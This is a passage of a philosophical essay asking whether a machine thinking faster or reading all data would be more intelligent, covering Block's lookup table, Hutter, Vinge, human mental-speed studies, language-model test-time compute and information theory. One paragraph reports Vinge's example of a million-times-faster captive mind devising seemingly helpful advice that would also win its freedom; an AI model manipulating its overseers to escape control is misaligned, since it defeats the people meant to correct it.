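Perfect play at chess would not show general intelligence, because the labels would be of no use for draughts, let alone for medicine or law. Satisfiability is a quite different sort of example, though the paper groups it with chess. It is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The same method would assign the philosophers' beds, solve large Sudoku puzzles and find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Gödel wrote in his letter that a fast enough method for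 finding proofs could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, except for choosing the axioms. In 2011 nobody had shown that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability was impossible, though Aaronson reported that nearly all complexity theorists worked on the assumption that it was. On this reading, a machine with such a method would have about as good a claim to fundamentally new functionality as any machine could.

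### Block's lookup table

A table of chess labels resembles, on a small scale, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block's machine can hold an hour's typed conversation with a judge. A large team of programmers, with a lot of time and money, lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

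Block's machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, but he concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other.

If Block is right, premise 4 has a problem that doesn't depend on Newton or the average adult. For the length of a test, the machine can give the same outputs as Aunt Bertha for the same inputs, so it computes the same function, but she is intelligent and it is not. Two systems can then differ completely in intelligence while computing the same functions, so a machine might surpass people in intelligence without computing anything new. The last step needs some caution, because Block says he uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not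 the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Still, if what happens inside a system determines whether it thinks, it would be surprising if that had no bearing on how well it thinks.

Block argues that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. This is his answer to the objection that nobody could build the machine. His rough estimate is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed the judge 500 characters at a time and about 50 turns, and calculated more than 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.

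Other writers have focused on size itself. Aaronson lists Parberry, Levesque and Shieber, along with Block, among those who had already discussed whether the resources needed to pass a Turing test grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the test. Much of that discussion was about Searle's Chinese room. Searle's critics agreed that a gigantic table would understand nothing, but denied that this is evidence about a compact program that gives the same answers. They said that explaining how a small program could do this would require supposing that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons. Efficiency would then be evidence of a mind, and perhaps part of what makes something a mind. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

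Šekrst and Skansi do endorse something like it. They say a huge table computes answers without solving problems, just as a program that prints random numbers from 0 to 18 will sometimes give the right sum of two digits without having any procedure for addition. Their other example makes the line between lookup and problem-solving less sharp. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 on paper also uses a lookup, because the child knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56. A table of all multiplications would leave the child nothing to work out, but here the child is solving the problem, because a small table and a general procedure together cover endlessly many multiplications.

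Block anticipated the appeal to efficiency and offers a dilemma. If intelligence requires a method whose use of resources never grows exponentially, people may fail the test, because human brains may also rely on methods that would grow this way on longer tasks. If it requires only that exponential growth come late enough not to matter in practice, some smaller version of his table might qualify. He also describes a machine that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in the body. It could run for years without exponential growth, and Block thinks it still wouldn't be intelligent. This argument is less convincing, because many people would say that such a complete simulation contains the person's thinking.

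McDermott objects without claiming that efficiency is part of intelligence. He agrees that the table would be a mere recording if programmers or actors had thought up all the replies, but he describes another way to make it. Suppose scientists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. It could go through only finitely many states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could rewrite it as an immense branching table with an entry for each state it might reach. McDermott regards that table as an optimised version of the program, with the same intelligence and a shorter life, and concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that it is intelligent. But the rewriting may amount to running the program through every possible conversation and storing the results, in which case the table looks like a recording again. Even if McDermott is right, the table gets its intelligence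 from the program it came from, and nobody can tell from its inputs and outputs which kind of table it is.

### The email machine under each reading

If the only test is what can be computed in principle, the email machine computes no new function. If human minds can compute what no Turing machine can, the machine belongs to a lower computational class than they do, although it could still catch more robbers than the police do.

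On the feasible-time reading, the answer depends on what "feasible" means. If it means in time to prevent the crime, the machine does something no police force can. If it means that reading time grows polynomially with the number of messages, the machine may do nothing new, because reading twice as many messages takes twice as long for both a machine and a staff of clerks. The clerks are slower by a large but fixed factor, and more clerks would make up for it. If everyone in a country spent as much time reading a neighbour's email as writing their own, a human would read most messages the same day. No country would tolerate this, but the obstacles are labour and privacy, which have little to do with the limits of human thought.

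The answer changes when no single message reveals the plot. Suppose five people are planning a robbery, and the plan can be discovered only by reading their five mailboxes together. A billion mailboxes contain about 8 × 10⁴² groups of five. A machine that compared 10¹⁸ groups a second would need around 3 × 10¹⁷ years to check them all, and if it didn't know the size of the group in advance, the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the number of mailboxes. Besides all the mail and a very fast processor, the machine would need a way to tell which few mailboxes are worth comparing. If it started with people who write to each other, which any detective would think of, it would only be doing police work quickly. If the plotters never wrote to one another and the machine still picked out the right five, it would have to be using a method that no detective has.

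## Does thinking faster make a mind more intelligent?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello dismiss the alien chess players by relying on what they call "Chalmers' observation", that speed on its own is nothing to get excited about. But Chalmers only assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent. He gives no evidence for this because a decision about how to use a word needs none. For the same reason, nobody else can use it as evidence against the view that a sufficiently fast mind would be more intelligent.

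Chalmers himself seems to forget the assumption when he replies to his critics. He describes a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks it would be many levels above people, perhaps not as far as people are above mice, but at least as far as they are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so to do the work of 300 physicists who never slept, the being would have to think about 47 billion times faster than one of them. Its thoughts would not have to be any better than theirs, so under the original assumption it would be exactly as intelligent as a single physicist.

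In the same reply, Chalmers admits that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, and then stipulating which count as improvements in intelligence. This is sensible, but it doesn't help the sceptics much, because a believer in the Singularity could stipulate that both count.

### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

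Chalmers made this concession to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asks what happens when either an agent or the environment it acts in speeds up.

Suppose that engineers run a simulated society on a computer, including the people and everything around them, and then double the computer's speed. The inhabitants think twice as fast, but their clocks also run twice as fast, so they notice nothing. If they have a window onto the real world, the people outside will look slower to them, though not stupider. Nobody inside makes a better decision than before. (Chalmers replies that in practice there would probably be something that hadn't sped up, which the inhabitants could use for comparison.)

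If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to having very slow colleagues who become faster. You would get more done, but to them you would seem slower. In the extreme case the agent has instant access to all information, which is the email machine's other advantage.

If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each event, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions for every hour that passes in the world. But it also receives less new information in each hour of its own time, which may limit how much the extra thinking can achieve.

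A faster computer speeds up a machine's thinking but not outside events, such as changes in the weather or a gang's planning of a robbery. If a machine that reads email ran a thousand times faster, it could compare a suspicious message with a thousand times as many others before the next one arrived. But it still couldn't work out where the gang will meet if its members haven't decided yet.

Hutter doubts that there is a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, mainly because many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which give better answers the longer they run. Most chess programs work like this. In an hour, the same program looks further ahead on a faster computer and finds better moves. Someone who saw only the moves couldn't tell whether the software or the hardware had improved.

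The extra time helps only if the program can use it. For simple, well-defined problems, some algorithms would find the best possible answer if they ran forever, but in more realistic situations, where the program has to learn, they stop improving before they reach it. A perfect tic-tac-toe player wouldn't play any better with a faster brain. If intelligence in general has a ceiling like this, minds near it can differ only in speed and information. If people were already fairly close to it, they could record a much faster society, play the recording in slow motion and follow what was going on. Hutter doubts that people are anywhere near such a ceiling but can't rule it out.

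Hutter also asks about two programs that always give the same outputs, one of which is faster because it uses a more efficient method. If faster hardware doesn't make a machine more intelligent, it isn't obvious why faster software should. A story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss suggests an answer. Gauss's schoolteacher is supposed to have told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. The other children started on 99 additions, but Gauss noticed that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and wrote down 5,050. Any child who added correctly would have reached the same total, so Gauss's only visible advantage was finishing first, but people tell the story because they admire his shortcut, not how quickly he could write.

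A classmate who could do additions at 50 times the normal rate might have finished at about the same time as Gauss. The teacher could have told them apart by asking for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10,000. Gauss would still have needed only one multiplication, but the classmate would have taken a hundred times as long as before. So people can often test Chalmers's distinction between speed and algorithms by making the problem larger, though the test doesn't settle what to call intelligence.

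### The fast dog and the fast human

The best-known example of speed without intelligence comes from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) uses this example to argue against the Singularity, saying that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not bypass.

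Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has tried the experiment. He says that people have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and that a dog's neural network is very similar to a human's. He thinks a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess with thousands of years of training. He answers the possible objection that dogs lack the brain structures chess requires by mentioning people who are missing most of their brain but have nearly normal abilities. He regards the argument as speculation until somebody can simulate a dog accurately.

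He is right that nobody has done the experiment, but his examples are about training rather than speed. A dog whose brain ran a thousand times faster wouldn't get a thousand times as many lessons, because its trainer would still talk at the normal rate. Like Hutter's agent that speeds up alone, the dog would have very little to think about in the extra time. The people with missing brain tissue are also weak evidence, since their remaining tissue is still human. Hutter assumes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs more intelligent than worms, even if nobody can say exactly why. If so, minds can differ a great deal in something other than speed.

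Walsh's own paper contains some evidence that processing power matters more than the dog example suggests. He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that neural networks had failed to break records in speech recognition because they were too small. Faster hardware made larger networks practical, and these did break records. But the researchers used the extra power to build a larger network and train it on more data, whereas the dog example only speeds up the same mind.

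Vinge took speed seriously despite the dog example. In his reply to the 2012 chapter, which Eden and colleagues printed, he wrote that most people find it hardest to accept that a computer could run a mind equivalent to a human one. The Turing test is a fairly good criterion for that. Anyone who accepts that a machine might pass then only has to imagine it running much faster. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity", and he thinks it gives the debate a goal as specific as the Turing test.

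In 1993, Vinge gave the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors. For each day that passes for the captors, the prisoner has about 2,700 years to devise helpful advice that would also lead to freedom. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner.

Vinge therefore does explain how a superhuman machine would differ from a person, though not in terms of computable functions, which is what the chapter asks for. A sped-up copy of an ordinary person would, like the aliens, be merely fast, but it would be much more impressive. The aliens can use their speed only to run one known algorithm for one game, whereas the sped-up person could apply it to anything a person can think about, including the design of machines.

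Vinge agrees that speed isn't everything. He calls superhumanity that comes only from speed "weak" because he believes superhuman intelligence would involve much more than a faster clock. He thinks the best guesses about life after the Singularity come from considering "strong superhumanity", which is close to what Nick Bostrom later called quality superintelligence. But his comparison between people and animals shows how hard it is to separate speed from quality. He says animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection can work, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He predicts that machines able to run such simulations even faster will be as different from people as people are from the lower animals. Here he treats a large enough difference in speed as a difference in kind. One could reply that people became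 faster than evolution because they had a new ability, which was to imagine what would happen without trying it. On that view, their speed came from having a better mind, much as Gauss finished first because he had seen the pattern.

### Tasks with a deadline

Some tasks have to be done within a time limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of live speech recognition. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow for it but could do it if it ran fast enough. Given a recording and plenty of time, the slow processor could produce the same transcript, but it couldn't take part in a conversation.

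Weather forecasters needed both a better method and enough speed, and neither could replace the other. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described spending about six weeks calculating by hand how the weather in one region would change over six hours. He imagined a huge hall where 64,000 clerks would do the arithmetic fast enough to keep up with the weather of the whole world. His trial forecast was badly wrong because of problems with the data and the method, which more clerks wouldn't have fixed. But even a correct forecast would have been useless if it arrived six weeks late.

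Driving involves much shorter deadlines. If a child runs in front of a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour and the driver takes a second and a half to brake, the car travels about 21 metres before it starts to slow. With a machine that reacts in a tenth of a second, it travels less than a metre and a half. Both make the same decision, which requires hardly any intelligence, so the machine seems only faster. However, it could also use some of the time it saved to check whether swerving would be safer than braking. A human driver could work that out only afterwards, so in an emergency the machine would make a better decision than any person could.

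These cases explain why speed and intelligence seem completely separate in some discussions and almost the same in others. Nobody minds how long Aristotle took to develop logic, because the work had no deadline. Vinge mentions that a human-equivalent mind might run on hardware so weak that it would be "literally slow". If such a mind took a thousand years to produce a great theorem, people would probably still call it brilliant, though they might never find out that it could hold a conversation. A definition of intelligence that includes success in the real world has to include meeting deadlines, because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. Hutter's preferred definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, seems to be of this kind if some of those environments also change in the meantime.

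A definition like that would give the email machine credit for warning people in time, which the test for being merely fast does not.

### Mental speed in people

Yampolskiy also points out that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a person who thought faster would get a higher score. This may only show that testers chose to reward speed, but psychologists have long suspected that some people are more intelligent because their brains are faster.

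*Binet's Error* explains the idea by comparing people to computers. Starting in the 1970s, researchers gave people tasks so easy that everyone could do them without error, such as reacting to a signal, and found that people who responded faster tended to have higher IQs. The researchers supposed that everyone was running essentially the same program for these tasks and that some people had faster processors. If speed fully explained differences in human intelligence, a brilliant person would be an ordinary person who thought faster, and it would be odd to deny that a machine could become more intelligent by speeding up. The main rival theory attributes general intelligence to cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking.

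People who react faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the relationship is small. *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with more than 53,000 participants and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and measures of mental speed such as reaction time. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that quicker people always scored higher. Squaring the correlation shows that speed statistically accounts for about 6% of the differences in intelligence between people.

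A later study found a much closer connection. In *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) recorded the electrical brain activity of 122 people as they completed reaction-time tasks in two laboratory sessions. The speed of higher-order processing, which comes after the brain has registered a signal, accounted for about 80% of the differences in general intelligence, though the sample was small for such a striking figure. Schubert and colleagues thought that more intelligent people benefit from more efficient transmission from attention and working memory processes at the front of the brain to memory storage further back. They did not conclude that these people's brains are faster throughout. The advantage they described is rather different from a higher clock speed, and may be closer to better organisation in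 a machine.

Neither result shows that speed causes intelligence, so the same group tried to change people's speed. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave participants nicotine through the skin to speed up their information processing. The experiment was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received nicotine. The nicotine made people faster but not more intelligent. This is better evidence on causation than any correlation, though nicotine can make people only a little faster, and Vinge was imagining a factor of a million. Training provides similar evidence, since people who practise tests of processing speed don't improve on other kinds of test.

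More intelligent people may take longer on difficult problems. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) analysed data on 1,176 young adults. People with higher general intelligence were faster on two simple tests of processing speed, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25. But they took longer to reach correct answers on a reasoning test with no time limit, which involved finding the hidden rules behind a pattern, with a correlation of 0.50.

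High scorers might have taken longer only because they reached harder questions, since the questions become harder and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each question separately. High scorers were faster to answer the first 8 questions correctly and slower on the other 16. Guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The test is multiple-choice, so some of the weaker participants' correct answers to hard questions were presumably quick guesses, which would make the high scorers look slow by comparison.

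Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. In the simulations, circuits with less synchronised activity settled on an answer too early, while more synchronised ones spent longer processing the evidence and made fewer mistakes. In the participants themselves, however, the correlation between average connectivity and the time they took was only 0.13, so the proposed mechanism is much less certain than the results on the test.

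This need not contradict the findings of Schubert and colleagues. A person can take each mental step quickly and still finish later by taking more steps, as a chess program on a fast computer does if it uses its full hour. None of this matters much for Chalmers's assumption, because two things can be conceptually independent and still usually go together, as height and weight do. But the human evidence counts against treating intelligence as simply processor speed. People who do well on hard problems seem to succeed partly because they don't stop too soon, and the extra time helps only if they know how to use it.

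### Giving a language model more time

Researchers can run an experiment on language models that nobody can run on a dog. They can keep a trained model unchanged, let it do more computation on each question, and compare it with a better model. The computation a model uses to answer a question is called test-time compute. It can go into a longer chain of reasoning or into many separate attempts.

A faster computer lets a model attempt a problem more times, but it doesn't change the probability p that each attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of finding the answer within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. If it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, making 500 attempts makes practically no difference, and if p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

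Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested this trade-off on competition mathematics. They let a model revise its answers or search through possible solutions, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation. On questions where the smaller model already had a reasonable success rate, extra time could help it outperform the larger one. On the hardest questions, extra time helped very little, and using the computation to train a larger model worked better.

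Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models many attempts at each problem. One open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The comparison depends on automatic tests that can identify a working repair. For problems without such tests, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer or having another model choose, but these methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Further attempts kept producing correct answers, but neither method reliably identified them.

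Researchers have also argued over whether some training merely makes models faster in this sense. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when allowed many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the models to reach solutions they could already find in fewer attempts, and had slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, could add new abilities.

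One reply is that the original models were sometimes right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct, and the trained models kept their advantage. Another reply is that the training had been too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider variety of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve however many attempts it was given.

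The dispute also depends on how many attempts we count. A program that types random symbols will eventually produce every proof, as in Gödel's case of listing all the strings, but nobody would say it already knows them. A few hundred attempts is a much more reasonable limit, so Yue and colleagues have a point about the models they tested. But if training raises a model's chance of success from one in a billion to one in two, calling the result "only faster" leaves out most of what has changed.

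The models in these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the arithmetic still holds. More time can replace a better model when the model has some realistic chance of success and there is a way to recognise a correct answer, such as tests for a program or a computer check for a proof. It is a poor replacement when the solution needs an idea that the model almost never has, when necessary facts are missing, or when right and wrong answers look the same. For example, a machine that reads an ambiguous email a thousand times may conclude 600 times that the writer is planning a robbery. If the other 400 readings are just as plausible, the machine needs more evidence, which faster reading won't provide.

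## Does access to all data make a mind more intelligent?

Rereading an ambiguous email doesn't help much, but reading the writer's other emails might. The email machine has those and everyone else's. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello count both access to data and processing speed as power, but they are different advantages. A slow reader can compensate by taking longer, but taking longer won't help a reader who has only half the mail find out what is in the other half.

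Having more data is also different from thinking better. A weak student with a copy of the answers will beat a strong student in an exam, but nobody would say the weak student had become more intelligent. It is less clear whether someone has become more intelligent if they have read a whole library and use it to solve problems that aren't in any of the books.

### The value of free information

Good wrote about the value of evidence in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Ten years earlier, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. His example was a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A gambler can calculate the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that and many other facts about the race. Both probabilities are correct for the evidence they use, but any sensible gambler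 would rather rely on the second.

Good argued that more evidence leads to better decisions on average. Suppose the police think there is a 10% chance of a robbery at a certain bank tonight. Guarding the bank costs £20,000 and prevents the robbery, which would otherwise cost £100,000. If they have to decide now, they will leave the bank unguarded, at an expected cost of £10,000. If they can first read an email that shows whether there will be a robbery, they will need to guard the bank only one time in ten, so the expected cost falls to £2,000. An email that could raise the probability to 15% at most would be worth nothing to them, because they would still leave the bank unguarded.

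Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the general proof. Let f(j, k) be the expected value of action j if the evidence turns out to be k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the expected value of looking at the evidence and then acting, and the right side is the expected value of acting at once. Looking lets a person choose the best action for each k instead of a single action for every k. It can't be worse in expectation, because they can still take the action they would have taken without looking. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the evidence is. Torsell shows that Good was not the first to reach this conclusion. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

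The theorem applies to an ideal reasoner, who has exact probabilities, updates them correctly and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who says only that the chance of a robbery is between 5% and 30%. The theorem also requires that gathering evidence not change the facts, as it would if the gang heard that the police were reading its mail and picked another night. And the theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still lead an ideal reasoner to the wrong bank on a particular night.

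One objection to Good was that Ayer had asked about evidence people already have, whereas Good's theorem is about gathering more. Good replied that stored evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation, worth making if it takes negligible resources. The email machine may store a billion mailboxes, but consulting them all would take substantial resources. Hutter similarly argues that instant access to all information will usually improve an agent's decisions, which one might call an increase in intelligence, but that there should be a limit to how much an agent with limited computing power can usefully process or even search.

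In Good's proof, the reasoner thinks in the same way before and after seeing the evidence. Free information therefore increases the reasoner's intelligence if intelligence means making decisions that turn out well, but not if it means reasoning well from whatever information one has.

### What thinking can't add

Information theory limits what anyone can get out of data, however well they think. Let W be the gang's plan, X the mail, and Y whatever the machine produces by analysing the mail. The mutual information I(X; W) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about W. Its unit is the bit, which is the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The data processing inequality, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it, is

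I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Suppose the gang is equally likely to rob any of eight banks, which makes three bits of uncertainty. If the mail rules out six of them, it supplies two bits, and no analysis of the mail can supply the third. A detective who knows that this gang prefers banks near a motorway might do better, but that knowledge is data that isn't in the mail. The inequality applies equally to Newton, AI++ and the email machine.

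Thinking can still make data more useful. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are close to worthless to an ordinary reader. The paper therefore defines a measure of usable information that depends on the methods a reader is able to use. Decrypting the messages raises this measure from about zero to something substantial, so the paper says that computation can create usable information, which violates the data processing inequality.

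*Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but denies any violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the inequality limits what the data contain and the new measure describes what a particular reader can get out of them. Access to more mail can add information to the data, while better thinking only helps the reader extract what is already there. For a reader with limited computing power, that help can reveal the plan when it would otherwise have learned nothing.

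Finzi and colleagues extend this argument to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, which fit on a page, and ended with megabytes of learned strategy. Classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, since everything in the strategy follows from the rules and a short training program. Finzi and colleagues attribute this odd result to the theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power.

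A reader may also have to learn things that the writer never needed. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story, a model has to work out who did it from the clues, whereas the author may have picked the murderer first and added the clues afterwards. Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with a program that generated sequences of eight symbols by looking up in a table how likely each symbol was to follow another. They showed a language model the sequences and only part of the table. The model learned to use the part it had and to estimate the rest from the sequences, though the program had never estimated anything. The setting was very simple, but the result counts against the idea that a machine trained on people's writing can learn only the skills people used to write it.

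### A plot split between two mailboxes

In some cases access to data is worth more than any amount of intelligence. Suppose a planner wants to tell two robbers, Anna and Ben, whether tonight's robbery will go ahead, and the chances are even. The planner tosses a coin to choose red or blue and emails that colour to Anna. The planner emails Ben the same colour if the robbery is off and the other colour if it is on, then destroys every other record. Anyone who knows this scheme can tell whether the robbery is on by reading both emails, but someone who reads only one can do no better than guess, however intelligent they are.

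Anna's email depends only on the coin, so someone who reads it learns nothing about the robbery. The same is true of Ben's, which is equally likely to be red or blue whether the robbery is on or off. But anyone who has both emails and knows the code can see at once whether the colours differ. Programmers call this an "exclusive or", a statement that is true when exactly one of two things is true. If A and B are the two colours and W is whether the robbery will happen, then

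I(A; W) = 0, I(B; W) = 0, and I(A, B; W) = 1 bit.

By the data processing inequality, a superintelligence with access to only Anna's mailbox can do no better than guess, while a child with access to both mailboxes can answer correctly every time.

The email machine has both mailboxes among all the others, but it has no record of which two belong together. A billion mailboxes form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. If all eight billion people on Earth each checked one pair a second without rest, they would finish in about two years. If the planner had split the message among three robbers, there would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ groups to check, and the same people would need about 660 million years. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ groups a second would need half a second for the pairs, about five years for the groups of three, and more than a billion years for groups of four.

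These figures depend on the searchers recognising the right group when they see it. If many innocent people also get emails that consist of a single colour, about half the pairs among them will seem to signal a robbery, and most of the results will be false alarms.

A better method can greatly shorten the search. If Anna's and Ben's emails both contained the same unusual reference number, the machine could find the match by sorting the mailboxes by reference number instead of checking every pair. This would take about 30 billion comparisons, or fewer than four for each person on Earth. Filing clerks have long sorted records this way, so doing it wouldn't make the machine more than fast, but it would shorten the search more than a millionfold increase in speed would.

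By the test for being merely fast, finding the pair is an old function on a larger scale. Each comparison is trivial, and the people of the world could make all of them within two years. Finding a group of three also counts as an old function, because the test allows any amount of time, even the 660 million years people would need. But that is a strange standard for what ordinary people can do, and anyone who prefers a realistic limit will say that a new function appears when the machine goes from comparing two mailboxes to comparing three. It would be odd for that to be a *fundamental* change, since the machine does the same simple thing in both cases.

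The test also gives the clerks the same data as the machine, so it leaves out the machine's most important advantage here, which is access to more data. A slow computer that can read both mailboxes will outperform the fastest computer in the world if the faster one can read only Anna's. Calling the machine "merely fast" is therefore a little misleading, because part of its advantage over the police is that they aren't allowed to read everything.

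### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by combining two sets of published articles. In people with the syndrome, small blood vessels narrow too much in the cold, and fingers and toes turn white and painful. Medical researchers had reported that these patients often have unusually thick blood and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clump together too easily. Researchers studying diet had reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups took practically no notice of each other's work. Swanson read both and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

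DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested fish oil on patients with Raynaud's syndrome in a small controlled trial published in 1989. It helped patients with the primary form of the syndrome tolerate cold for longer, but didn't help those whose symptoms came from another disease.

Swanson called facts of this kind "undiscovered public knowledge". All the evidence was in libraries, and the reasoning that connected it was elementary. This seems to favour the view that reading everything is enough, and language models have since found forgotten results in mathematics by reading widely. The difficulty is choosing among the many connections that wide reading turns up. Ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million pairs, and most of those pairs probably have something in common, though it may be as trivial as both involving blood. Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser later developed a program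 called Arrowsmith, which lists terms that two sets of articles share, but a researcher still had to judge which terms were meaningful.

By the test, a machine that found the fish oil connection would be only fast, because Swanson found it on his own using a library. His most original step may have come earlier, when he realised that separate fields could each hold half of an answer and that someone could search for the halves. A machine that had read everything would not necessarily have thought to do that.

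### Intelligence as knowledge and as learning

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought intelligence was mostly a matter of knowledge. His early program Eurisko discovered new rules of thumb but eventually stopped finding useful ones. Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense facts by hand, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. He hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading. His staff entered tens of millions of statements over the following decades, but Cyc never became able to learn that way.

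The economist Robin Hanson took up Lenat's view in a 2008 debate about the intelligence explosion. Hanson argued that a powerful mind consists mainly of many useful pieces of knowledge and that its basic design matters much less. If so, a machine that gained access to all digital data and absorbed it would become more intelligent. But Hanson thought it unlikely that one machine would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, because knowledge comes from many places and accumulates piece by piece.

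In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the learner already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. He argued that a developer with unlimited training data can reach almost any level of skill at a given task, so skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. Suppose a detective learns to recognise a certain kind of fraud from ten cases and a machine learns to recognise it equally well from ten million. By Chollet's definition, the detective is far more intelligent. Another ten million cases might make the machine better at recognising the fraud without making it any more intelligent.

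Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds some support in ordinary usage for defining intelligence as the ability to learn, since people call children gifted for learning quickly, not for knowing a lot. But Chen rejects the definition, partly because children learn better than adults in many ways and few people think intelligence declines after childhood. Another objection is that learners can overtake one another. One student may master the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast, and the definition doesn't settle which is more intelligent.

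Chen also objects that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people. This objection is weaker, because Chollet's measure counts how much experience a learner needs, not how long it takes. A machine that needs hundreds of thousands of examples therefore scores low, however quickly it reads them.

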